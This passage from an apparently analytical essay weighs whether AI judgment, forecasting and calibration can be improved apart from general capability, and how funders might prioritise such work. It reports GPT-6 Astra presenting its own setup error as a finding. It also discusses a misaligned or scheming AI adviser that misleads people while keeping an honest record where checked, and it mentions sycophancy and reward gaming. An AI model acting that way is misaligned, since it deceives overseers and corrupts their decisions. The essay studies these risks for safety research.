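so *q* has to be above 5/6, or about 83%. The harm could easily be the larger of the two numbers. An aligned strategist still has to persuade people, while a misaligned one may need only to outwit them.

A system's advice to pause wouldn't show that it was aligned either, because a misaligned system also has reason to fear a successor that might not share its goals. One of Dai's commenters expects that AI systems that refuse to improve themselves will mostly get their way only if they have already taken over.

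A reply to Dai suggests reducing the trade-off by building AI tools that improve the strategy of human *groups*. For the town council, such a tool might list the assumptions behind the sea wall and prompt the councillors to say who had checked the river. The councillors would still choose the goal and make the decision, so a misaligned model would have fewer chances to act. This approach also requires no change to the underlying model. The danger remains because a reckless group can use the same tool, and a developer can put the same model inside an agent that acts alone.

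### Judgment in real work

Few tests measure strategic competence directly, but Epoch AI has run a similar test by giving models its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had roughly the background information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt at each task. The score was the share of Epoch AI's quality criteria that the output met.

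*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The sea-wall council made the same kind of error by not questioning how it had set up the problem.

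In November, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index were roughly tied on that index but far apart on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

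A 17-point gap between equally capable models is what we would expect to see if strategic insight and capability were statistically separable, but the sample is small. Suppose the November round also had about 11 tasks. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points (25/√11), and 17 points would be hard to attribute to luck. If the standard deviation was 45 points, the standard error would be about 14, and luck could easily explain the gap.

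The gap may also have little to do with judgment. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but 3 points behind on the software version. Epoch AI had earlier found Claude models unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer, and a test in which models work alone with office software would reward that skill. Comparing the two models on only the judgment-heavy tasks would be more informative.

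A separate Epoch AI experiment tested how well agents choose what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was a tough standard, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a human idea that had already worked, and many human research projects would also have fallen short of it.

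### Forecasting

Researchers have measured forecasting more thoroughly than any other part of strategic judgment. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Expert forecasters beat the best language model at the time.

Models have since come closer to the best human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to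 November 2027.

AI systems seem to have reached the level of superforecasters early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events.

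Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate. If Google DeepMind's entry and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap in the superforecasters' favour at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 14% of the time. For Cassi AI's entry, the figure was 41%.

Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison is between improving AI systems and human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the best AI system's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039), but the July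 result superseded that figure.

Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence that AI systems have good judgment about novel events, because human and AI forecasters both receive the current market price, which already sums up many people's judgment. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came close to the price, so a forecaster could reach their level just by copying it.

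The steady improvement in forecasting is a trend over time, so it can't show whether forecasting would improve without a rise in general capability. Cassi AI's result suggests that it can to some extent, because the procedure built around the models contributes to the forecasts without changing the models. But the steps in that procedure, such as searching, splitting up a problem and comparing several answers, would help with many other tasks too.

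A small specialised model that forecasts well would be better evidence. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* describes one that runs on a single graphics chip and performs well compared with much larger models, though so far this is only the company's claim about its own product. If independent tests confirm it, and the model is unremarkable at other tasks, then short-range forecasting is at least partly separable from general capability.

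Even if a model matched the superforecasters' Brier score, that would be little evidence that it could forecast rare catastrophes. Suppose an adviser puts the yearly chance of a surge over the sea wall at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The average penalty in Brier score is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times as large, so the mistake would barely affect a leaderboard. But it could lead the council to the wrong decision. If a surge would cost €1 billion and preventing it costs €5 million a year, a council that trusted the adviser would reject prevention, because it would expect to lose only €1 million a year to surges when the true expected loss is €10 million.

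Keeping records wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. If the true chance of a surge were 1% a year, the town would still have about a 37% chance of going a hundred years without one.

### Where the answers run out

Lukas Finnveden's article for Forethought divides forecasting by how far ahead it reaches, because that determines what a developer can train on. The last column is a simple calculation of how many times in a decade someone could make a forecast, wait for the result and start again.

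| Horizon | What developers could learn from | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Short, such as tomorrow's news | Vast numbers of questions that AI systems write, answer and check against the next day's paper | about 3,650 |
| Medium, 1 to 12 months | Real outcomes, but too few to teach a model much by trial and error | 20 at six months |
| Long, over a year | No outcomes in time for training, so human feedback | 1 at ten years |

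Asking thousands of questions in each round helps a developer less than it seems, because one surprise, such as a war or a pandemic, can change the answers to many of them at once. ForecastBench's results come mostly from short-term forecasts. A system can appear on its main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts, so the system's first scores depend on events only weeks away.

Short-range forecasters could therefore rely on rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. But if developers are to apply lessons from medium-range forecasts to long-range ones, as Finnveden suggests, they need lessons that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly". An enormous prompt that gives good results for no known reason would help little, because nobody could tell whether it would still work for forecasts ten years ahead.

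Finnveden also wants tests in which a team makes AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible on medium-range questions, to see whether people notice. If people end up with terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming system could also fool them about long-range questions. This bears on Dai's worry because a misaligned strategist could make its record look excellent by forecasting honestly whenever it expected somebody to check, and mislead people only about the distant future.

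A forecasting test supplies the question, so none of these horizons covers the sea-wall council's first mistake. To test for that mistake, researchers could give a model the papers that a real council or company had at the time, ask only for advice, and see whether it raised the issue that later turned out to matter. Running this test on matched copies of a model, with and without training in strategy, would help show what the training added at fixed capability. Neither Epoch AI's work tests nor the forecasting leaderboards do this.

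The model would have to be trained without any information about what happened next. Finnveden hopes somebody will train a competent model on no data from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly even 300. This is surprisingly hard, because publishers update old articles in ways that reveal later events. The longest gaps would also require a lot of artificial training text, and the models that wrote it would themselves have been trained on later events.

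The people grading the advice would also know the outcome. They might call a council wise for ignoring a river that happened not to flood, or an adviser alarmist for warning about a surge that had a 1% chance and never came. To grade fairly, they would have to judge each warning by what the council could have known at the time, so the score would again depend on human judgment about strategy.

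## What partial separability implies for funding

Funders can judge each component of wisdom separately, without a verdict on wisdom as a whole. Knowing only that wisdom is partly separable from capability doesn't tell them what to fund, because the evidence differs between components. Among the models of 2024, knowledge of everyday morality rose almost in step with capability, while calibration, by one standard measure, was nearly unrelated to it. The evidence on strategic insight is thin, and funders have to decide before researchers have settled how to grade strategic advice.

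Even if one component of wisdom can clearly be separated from capability, it isn't necessarily a good thing to fund. Relabelling a model's confidence levels improves its calibration without changing its answers, so calibration is about as separable as a trait can be. But if every AI company is going to do this next spring because customers complain, a charity that pays for it now gets only a few extra months of better-calibrated models. A funder also has to ask how much a gain matters, how long it lasts and whether it would have happened anyway.

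### A rough estimate

For grants of equal size, say $1 million each, one can combine these questions as follows:

priority = stakes × direct gain × share industry will not supply × share that persists − cost of spillover

The stakes are the harm that one extra point of a component prevents, and the direct gain is the number of points the grant adds at fixed capability. The benefit includes only the part of this gain that companies would not have produced themselves and that still makes a difference when systems become dangerous. The spillover harm is the damage done by any extra general capability, measured in the same units as the benefit.

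The numbers below are invented, and spillover is zero for now.

| Component | Stakes | Direct gain | Share industry will not supply | Share that persists | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strategic insight | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

In this example, calibration is ten times as easy to move as strategic insight, yet both have a priority of 1. Modest changes in the inputs would break the tie. If AI companies start competing on calibration and the share of the work they leave undone falls from 0.2 to 0.1, calibration's priority drops to 0.5, half that of strategic insight. If researchers find that strategic insight is three times as movable as the table assumes, its priority rises to 3, and if it is only a third as movable, its priority falls to 1/3, well below calibration's.

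A funder can use this to work out what a measurement is worth. Suppose the funder has $10 million and thinks strategic insight has a one in four chance of being three times as movable as in the table, and a three in four chance of being a third as movable. The expected multiplier is still 1 (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1/3), so without more information, $10 million buys an expected 10 units of benefit whichever component the funder picks.

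Suppose the funder first spends $1 million on an experiment that settles the question. The remaining $9 million goes to strategic insight at 3 units per million if the result is favorable, and to calibration at 1 unit per million if it isn't. That averages 1.5 units per million, or 13.5 in total. The experiment would be worth buying at any price below about $3.3 million. If the $1 million experiment gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the total would still be 11.7.

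The case for funding the experiment is much weaker for someone with $100,000, who can't afford it and would have little money to redirect based on the result. So large funders have the best reason to pay for measurements, and everyone else benefits if those funders publish the results.

Experiments also take time. Cari Tuna, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that she wishes the funder had moved faster on lead poisoning. It identified the problem as a possible focus in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data. Lead damages children's brains irreversibly. In the estimate, delay reduces the share that persists. If a year of testing cut that share by a third for both components, the 13.5 units would shrink to 9, and the funder would have done better to guess than to test.

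### Adding the cost of spillover

Training in strategy may also improve a system's commercial negotiation or its management of a research laboratory. Suppose the harm from this spillover is 0.4. Strategic insight then has a priority of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and calibration is the better one to fund. If strategic insight is three times as movable, the spillover may triple too, since both could come from the same transfer of skill. Strategic insight would then have a priority of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, ahead of calibration again.

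But suppose the initial spillover cost is 1.2. The priority is then −0.2, and tripling both terms makes it −0.6. If the training turns out to work three times as well, it therefore does three times as much net harm. A funder who had paid for a test of judgment alone would see only the improvement and expand the programme. An experiment has to measure capability as well as judgment, because the break-even condition depends on both.

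Anyone who discounts the benefits for what industry would have done anyway has to discount the spillover in the same way.

A more basic worry is that people will take the final number too seriously. The Future of Life Foundation, which supports AI tools for better reasoning, cites six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence about the origin of COVID-19, whose results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Such analyses multiply many judgments about how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, so modest disagreements compound. The priority estimate multiplies fewer guesses, but its figure for the stakes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

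The guesses also depend on each other. Companies may neglect strategic insight because it is hard to improve, in which case a high share left undone is a sign of a low direct gain. Calibration is attractive to both companies and charities because the fix is cheap. The estimate is more useful for finding which guess would change a decision than for ranking projects with close scores.

### Gains that outlast the next model

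A project can look impressive for a year and then make no difference to the next generation of models, so it is easy to overestimate how long its benefits will last. Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought gives two tests for avoiding this mistake. A project should address a problem that more computing power won't solve by itself and that industry isn't already trying hard to solve. Finnveden expects much of the work that quickly improves AI systems' judgment to fail at least one test and stop mattering after a couple of years.

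To pass the test about computing power, a project should improve judgment through computation rather than by writing down what human experts know. Suppose a team wants a better forecaster of international crises. It could interview fifty analysts and turn their rules of thumb into a long set of instructions, but the next model may already apply most of those rules without being given them. Or it could build a system in which AI models write thousands of questions about coming events, forecast the answers and later check their forecasts. With more computing power and better models, this system would produce more and better questions.

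The test about industry rules out some work that would greatly improve judgment, such as learning to train models on AI-generated data or building agents that can easily use software designed for people.

Finnveden expected future forecasting systems to move freely between considerations instead of following hard-coded steps. But the system that led the ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026, almost two years after Finnveden's article, still relied on a procedure built around its models. Such procedures were evidently still useful then, although this doesn't show that any particular one lasted that long.

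Durability can conflict with low spillover. A system that writes and marks its own questions is durable because it provides an endless training signal, but a developer might well use that signal to make a general model more capable. Rules about border disputes from fifty analysts would not help with that. Finnveden partly addresses this conflict by favouring methods that help most where feedback is poor, such as scalable oversight, in which people use AI assistance to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Developers of new technology usually get good feedback already, so these methods should help them less. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured the difference.

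Some projects also have deadlines. Finnveden wants experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Researchers can later test an AI model on old events if they keep those events out of its training, but they can't make human volunteers forget the past few years, so they have to study how people reason about events before the outcomes are known. A developer who wants to train a model on documents in date order, so that it has seen nothing later than a given year, has to decide this before a large training run starts. Smaller trials would first have to show that the ordering doesn't damage the model.

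Finnveden doesn't regard short-lived work as worthless, since the people who do it may learn skills that help them improve later models faster.

### Benchmarks and demonstrations

A project can also do good indirectly, by showing people what AI may soon be able to do. Suppose somebody demonstrates an AI adviser that warns the sea-wall council about the river. The method may be obsolete in a year, but officials who saw the demonstration may set aside money for better advisers or demand that AI companies be open about their own. Starting early would also give the advisers a longer track record, which would help people decide later whether to trust them.

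Making a demonstration is far easier than making a lasting improvement, because its makers quickly learn whether it works. It doesn't matter if richer competitors later overtake them, as long as the right people have already noticed. Finnveden thinks a good benchmark may also be fairly durable, because developers can spend years trying to beat it.

Finnveden is only moderately enthusiastic, and doubts whether a specialised demonstration, such as a forecasting benchmark, would change anyone's mind. People may instead judge AI by how clever the latest model seems, or by how fast AI is changing the world around them.

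Events in 2026 weakly support this doubt. In July, AI systems roughly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a striking demonstration, yet Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund the same year. The support is weak because the fund closed before the July result, and Coefficient Giving may have had quite different reasons. Benchmarks can also create spillover, since training a model hard to beat one may make it more capable in general.

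### Matching the money to the component

A grant for training research makes sense only if training can improve the component of wisdom in question and AI companies will not do that work themselves. Other cases need different kinds of spending.

| What the evidence suggests about a component | What a funder might pay for |
|---|---|
| It is separable and companies neglect it | Research and training data |
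| It is separable and customers reward it | Independent measurement |
| It rises with capability | Early access, adoption and trust |
| It lags and nobody can move it | Time and human judgment |

Reducing sycophancy is a good candidate for funding, through both research and training data. More capable models were more sycophantic in the 2024 sample, and automated researchers have since found training methods that reduce the problem. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, points out that the market often rewards mild flattery because users like it. Industry will therefore leave much of this work undone. The same incentive could also undo funded improvements, because a company that profits from flattery may train it back in.

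Collecting data can be worth funding even before anyone knows how to use it. *AI for AI for epistemics* suggests collecting people's judgments about what wise decisions look like, or recording the internal discussions of researchers whose work someone may later want to automate. For strategic insight, a funder could pay to collect the old council papers needed for a test of unprompted advice.

Independent measurement is a good use of funding for calibration and admitting ignorance, at least on plain facts. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to reduce invented citations and similar errors without charitable help, because these errors embarrass them. It worries more about subtle biases that customers don't notice. An outside tester can help with both, and costs much less than training a model. Developers' own figures are a poor substitute, since two companies' "hallucination rates" may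 not measure the same thing.

Coefficient Giving also hopes that public results will push developers to compete to improve their models. This competition is useful only if the measures are good. If a tester published only how often models guess, a company could get the best score by having its model decline every question. A tester therefore needs to publish several measures together and change them when companies learn to exploit them.

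If a component of AI wisdom improves with capability anyway, a funder can still affect who benefits from it and how soon. Short-range forecasting may now be such a case. When Coefficient Giving wrote its call, AI forecasters had not yet matched superforecasters, but it thought leading models might do so before 2030 even without special training. Coefficient Giving saw this as a reason for excitement. By Finnveden's tests, it was also a reason to leave accuracy to the companies, although Finnveden had substantial input into the call.

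The parts of the call about using forecasts have held up better. A long record of accurate predictions often fails to convince decision-makers, so Coefficient Giving wanted tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast, and tools that break a vague question, such as a policy's overall effect, into measurable parts. For the sea-wall council, a single 30% chance of flooding is much less useful than separate forecasts for a higher wall, a river barrier and no change.

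Finnveden would like people inside AI companies to start building forecasting and strategy tools for their own leaders, because those leaders will have the strongest models first and their decisions matter a great deal. Governments matter too, but Finnveden guesses it is easier to improve the tools elsewhere and bring them to officials once they work well.

Judgment about which goals are worth pursuing may be a kind of wisdom that lags behind capability and that nobody can speed up. *AI for AI for epistemics* observes that people are bad at telling, in the moment, whether a philosophical clarification really clarifies something or just feels satisfying. Developers who reward answers that people find helpful could therefore end up with systems that are more persuasive but no wiser. The direct effect of such training on wisdom might even be negative.

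When a component of AI wisdom can't be sped up ahead of capability, a funder could still buy time by supporting work on slowing capability growth, keeping large decisions reversible, or helping people deliberate without handing the question to an AI. It would be a mistake to abandon research on that component completely, because it is hard to tell whether speeding it up is impossible or nobody has seriously tried.

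### When development becomes cheap

*AI for AI for epistemics* argues that the main obstacle to useful tools for working out what is true is changing. Such tools cover much of the spending on adoption and some of the research. Two years before the article, AI models were not good enough for many of them. By the time it was written, many could have worked on existing models, and the larger obstacle was that nobody had put serious effort into building them.

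That effort should get cheaper as AI systems take over more of the research and programming. According to the article, other things are likely to become scarce instead. Automated development may need a lot of computing power, so whoever can pay for it will be able to build strong tools quickly. People still have to adopt the tools and trust the right ones. Developers also need a way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. They can check forecasts of next month's news, but they mostly lack a way to check answers in philosophy.

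Partial separability affects how long the benefit of funding a tool lasts. Suppose a tool would cost $1 million in engineers' time today and $50,000 in computing time two years from now. Building it today means paying $950,000 extra to have it two years sooner. That could be well worth the money if governments will use the tool for irreversible decisions in those two years, or if it earns trust that makes it hard to replace later, but otherwise the extra money is wasted. Collecting human judgments is different, because its pace depends on the people involved and its cost may not fall much.

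The article recommends funding only work that AI won't soon be able to do, with one exception. It supports early work on self-play, in which a system improves by repeatedly testing itself against its own outputs, provided there is good reason to think the process leads towards the truth. Models may be able to gain a lot from the right procedure before they are capable enough to invent it. But a flawed procedure could also lead a system far from the truth before anyone noticed.

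Careful organisations also lose an advantage when development becomes cheaper. Building a tool that tracks misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which responsible groups tend to have more of. Once computing power is the main requirement, a propagandist can build a convincing rival. The article therefore recommends starting work on such tools early and making them open enough for outsiders to audit.

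The article also recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large philanthropies to pay for the computing power, because small charities can't afford it. But the richest funders may want tools that serve their own profits or politics. As a compromise, it suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build. Funding evaluations also suits calibration, for a somewhat different reason.

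### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $8–10 million through its call for forecasting and reasoning projects, which closed in February 2026. It expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years. Its stated reason was that people will have to make many high-stakes decisions about AI, perhaps under great time pressure, and are likely to make serious mistakes.

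In the call, Coefficient Giving also accepted that the work might speed up AI by producing training data or giving developers new benchmarks to beat. It thought the net effect was probably good because the funding was fairly modest, the projects would build on existing models instead of improving them, and work on calibration and transparency should make AI systems safer.

The modest scale is the weakest of these reasons. A small programme has a small spillover but also a small direct gain, so we can't tell from its size whether the gain is larger than the harm. The other reasons do bear on that comparison, and they are stronger for a fact-checking tool than for automatically generating questions for training forecasters, another of the call's examples.

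Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund was no longer active as of March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including the one for navigating advanced AI. It gave no reason in either notice.

The sums were never large compared with Coefficient Giving's other spending on AI. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. The most it planned to spend through the forecasting and reasoning call was about 6% of that.

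FLF has spent less but is still investing. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000–50,000 for twelve weeks in 2025 to people building AI tools for coordination and better reasoning, which it said could be "decisive in averting existential risk". According to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter, several projects from that year are continuing, some with FLF's support, but further fellowships are uncertain.

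In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for a competition on using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. By October it had awarded more than $200,000. Entrants worked on the origin of COVID-19, whether a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. FLF believes great investigations are rare mainly because they take so much diligence and time, which AI can help to supply. One of the competition's main criteria was whether a method would improve with better AI or more computing power, which is close to Finnveden's test.

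One winner shows how this money can support human judgment without replacing it. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes a website Lewis developed for mapping arguments. AI splits essays and videos into separate claims, and only people rate how true each claim is. Lewis won $5,000. The judges disagreed about the site's minimal design, and FLF suggested making it more useful to groups.

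Other funders support similar projects for different reasons. FIRE (2025), an American free-speech organisation, launched a $1 million programme of cash and computing credits with the Cosmos Institute. They feared that AI would become a hidden censor and wanted it to challenge people's assumptions instead. Grants are typically $1,000–10,000 for a prototype within 90 days, and the Cosmos Institute closed its latest round in July 2026. One project listed in Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* is a training method meant to expose signs that a model is gaming its rewards, so the programme also funds some research on models themselves.

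The Laude Institute made the largest single award, choosing a Cornell University team for $10 million over several years (*Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate*, 2026). That amount matches the top of Coefficient Giving's planned range for its whole call. The Cornell team will build tools that help communities manage public discussion and independently test the AI systems that take part. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave the Brookings Institution $100,000 to try out AI-assisted ways for groups to solve complex problems.

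Most of this money is for tools, measurement and trust. Little of it pays for training a model to judge better, and none of these programmes is specifically about strategic insight. The funders may have other goals, but the same pattern would also appear if tools were easier to propose and finish than a controlled training experiment.

### Several bets or one

The usual argument for funding several components is that nobody knows which guesses in the estimate are right. The first $1 million spent on a component also tends to buy the easiest improvements, so a second $1 million may do more good elsewhere. And if one weakness can ruin a decision, as Piran's lowest-score rule assumes, an adviser that is very well calibrated but has no sense of delayed consequences is still dangerous.

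Small early grants occasionally have very large effects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* recalls giving $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by some students. It became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving counts among its most important grantees. A funder that waited for proof would have missed it. But the letter picks out successes and doesn't show how many similar grants failed, so we can't tell how often they succeed.

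Spreading money thinly can leave experiments too small to detect real effects. Suppose training for one component adds 2 points to a test of judgment, and chance differences between identically trained copies have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 36 copies that receive this training and 36 that don't, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.7 points (3 × √(2/36)). The gain is nearly three times that, so researchers would probably detect it.

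If the same number of copies were divided equally among four components, each study would have only 9 trained copies and 9 untrained ones, and its standard error would rise to about 1.4 points. A real gain of 2 points would often be indistinguishable from luck. The funder would have paid for four studies and might still not know which component to support. Grants of $1,000–10,000 can fund many prototypes but are unlikely to pay for an experiment of this kind.

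FLF said it would rather give fewer, larger prizes to entries that impressed it than spread the money out. That makes sense for a competition, where the judges see the finished work before they pay. A funder choosing between proposals knows much less, so it has more reason to start with several small grants and expand the ones that do well.

There may also be too few good proposals to spread money across. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Its *Project Tailwind* calls talented people the bottleneck and is looking for founders for new organisations. If no capable person wants to run a matched experiment on strategic insight, giving the experiment a high priority will have no effect until someone finds or trains a person to run it.

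Starting small also assumes that there will be money to expand later, and funders disagree about how likely that is. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with the *Transformative AI Fund*. It is planning for a surge in donations larger than the field's existing organisations could absorb, so the new fund concentrates on new projects, including forecasting, with typical grants of $10,000–150,000.

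Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the opposite possibility. Much of the money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, and Chen asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. A funder who takes that risk seriously should pay now for the experiments and human data that take longest, even if this leaves less for exploring other components.
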